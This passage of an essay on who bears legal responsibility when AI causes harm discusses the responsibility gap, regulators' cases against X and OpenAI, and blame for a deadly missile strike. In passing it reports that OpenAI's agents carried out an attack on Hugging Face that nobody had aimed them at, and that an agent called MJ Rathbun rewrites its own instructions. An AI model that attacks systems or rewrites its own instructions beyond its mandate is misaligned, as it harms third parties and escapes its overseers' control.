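When AI causes harm, the law may be able to reach several people, each of whom can blame someone else. X pointed to its users, and OpenAI pointed to a boy who had broken its terms. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun could point out that it rewrites its own instructions. This is a practical version of what philosophers call the responsibility gap. It can arise whenever enough people have a share in the outcome, even if the machine is under human control.

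Meghan Houser (2026) thinks talk of rogue AI makes it easier to avoid blame. In *The Other AIs*, she calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on blame until it disappears. In her view, OpenAI presented the Hugging Face attack as the work of a mysterious creature it had discovered, when it should have admitted to making a weapon and committing a crime with it. She is right that the story of an uncontrollable machine flatters the company that built it. But most people would take "weapon" to mean that someone at OpenAI aimed the agents at Hugging Face, and nobody did. The company also published a list of the warnings its own staff had missed, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to shift the blame to its agents.

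People outside the companies also blame AI too quickly. After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, critics suspected an AI system. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The same standard would apply to the report about the Chinese ship, whatever the chatbot got wrong.

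A good deal of evidence counters the fear that nobody will be held responsible for harms involving AI. Ofcom opened its case within days of the first reports about Grok, and X changed its product under pressure from regulators. OpenAI promised changes after the Raines sued. These companies have known addresses, plenty of money and customers they want to keep, so they are much easier to pursue than a dictator with an army. Courts have also sent people to prison for crimes they committed with AI.

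Ofcom still listed its case against X as open in October, nine months after it began, and the Raines had no ruling by early 2026. Large investigations and lawsuits often take years, so these delays may be ordinary slowness rather than impunity, but outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference for a long time. Deterrence depends largely on whether people expect consequences, and an executive deciding today how much to spend on safeguards has few judgments to go by.

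Shambaugh's case comes closest to impunity, because the operator admitted to running the agent but has still not been named. Heavier fines on OpenAI or X would not change that. It might help to require anyone who lets an agent publish or write to strangers to attach a traceable name to it, though the people the rule would be meant for are the most likely to ignore it.
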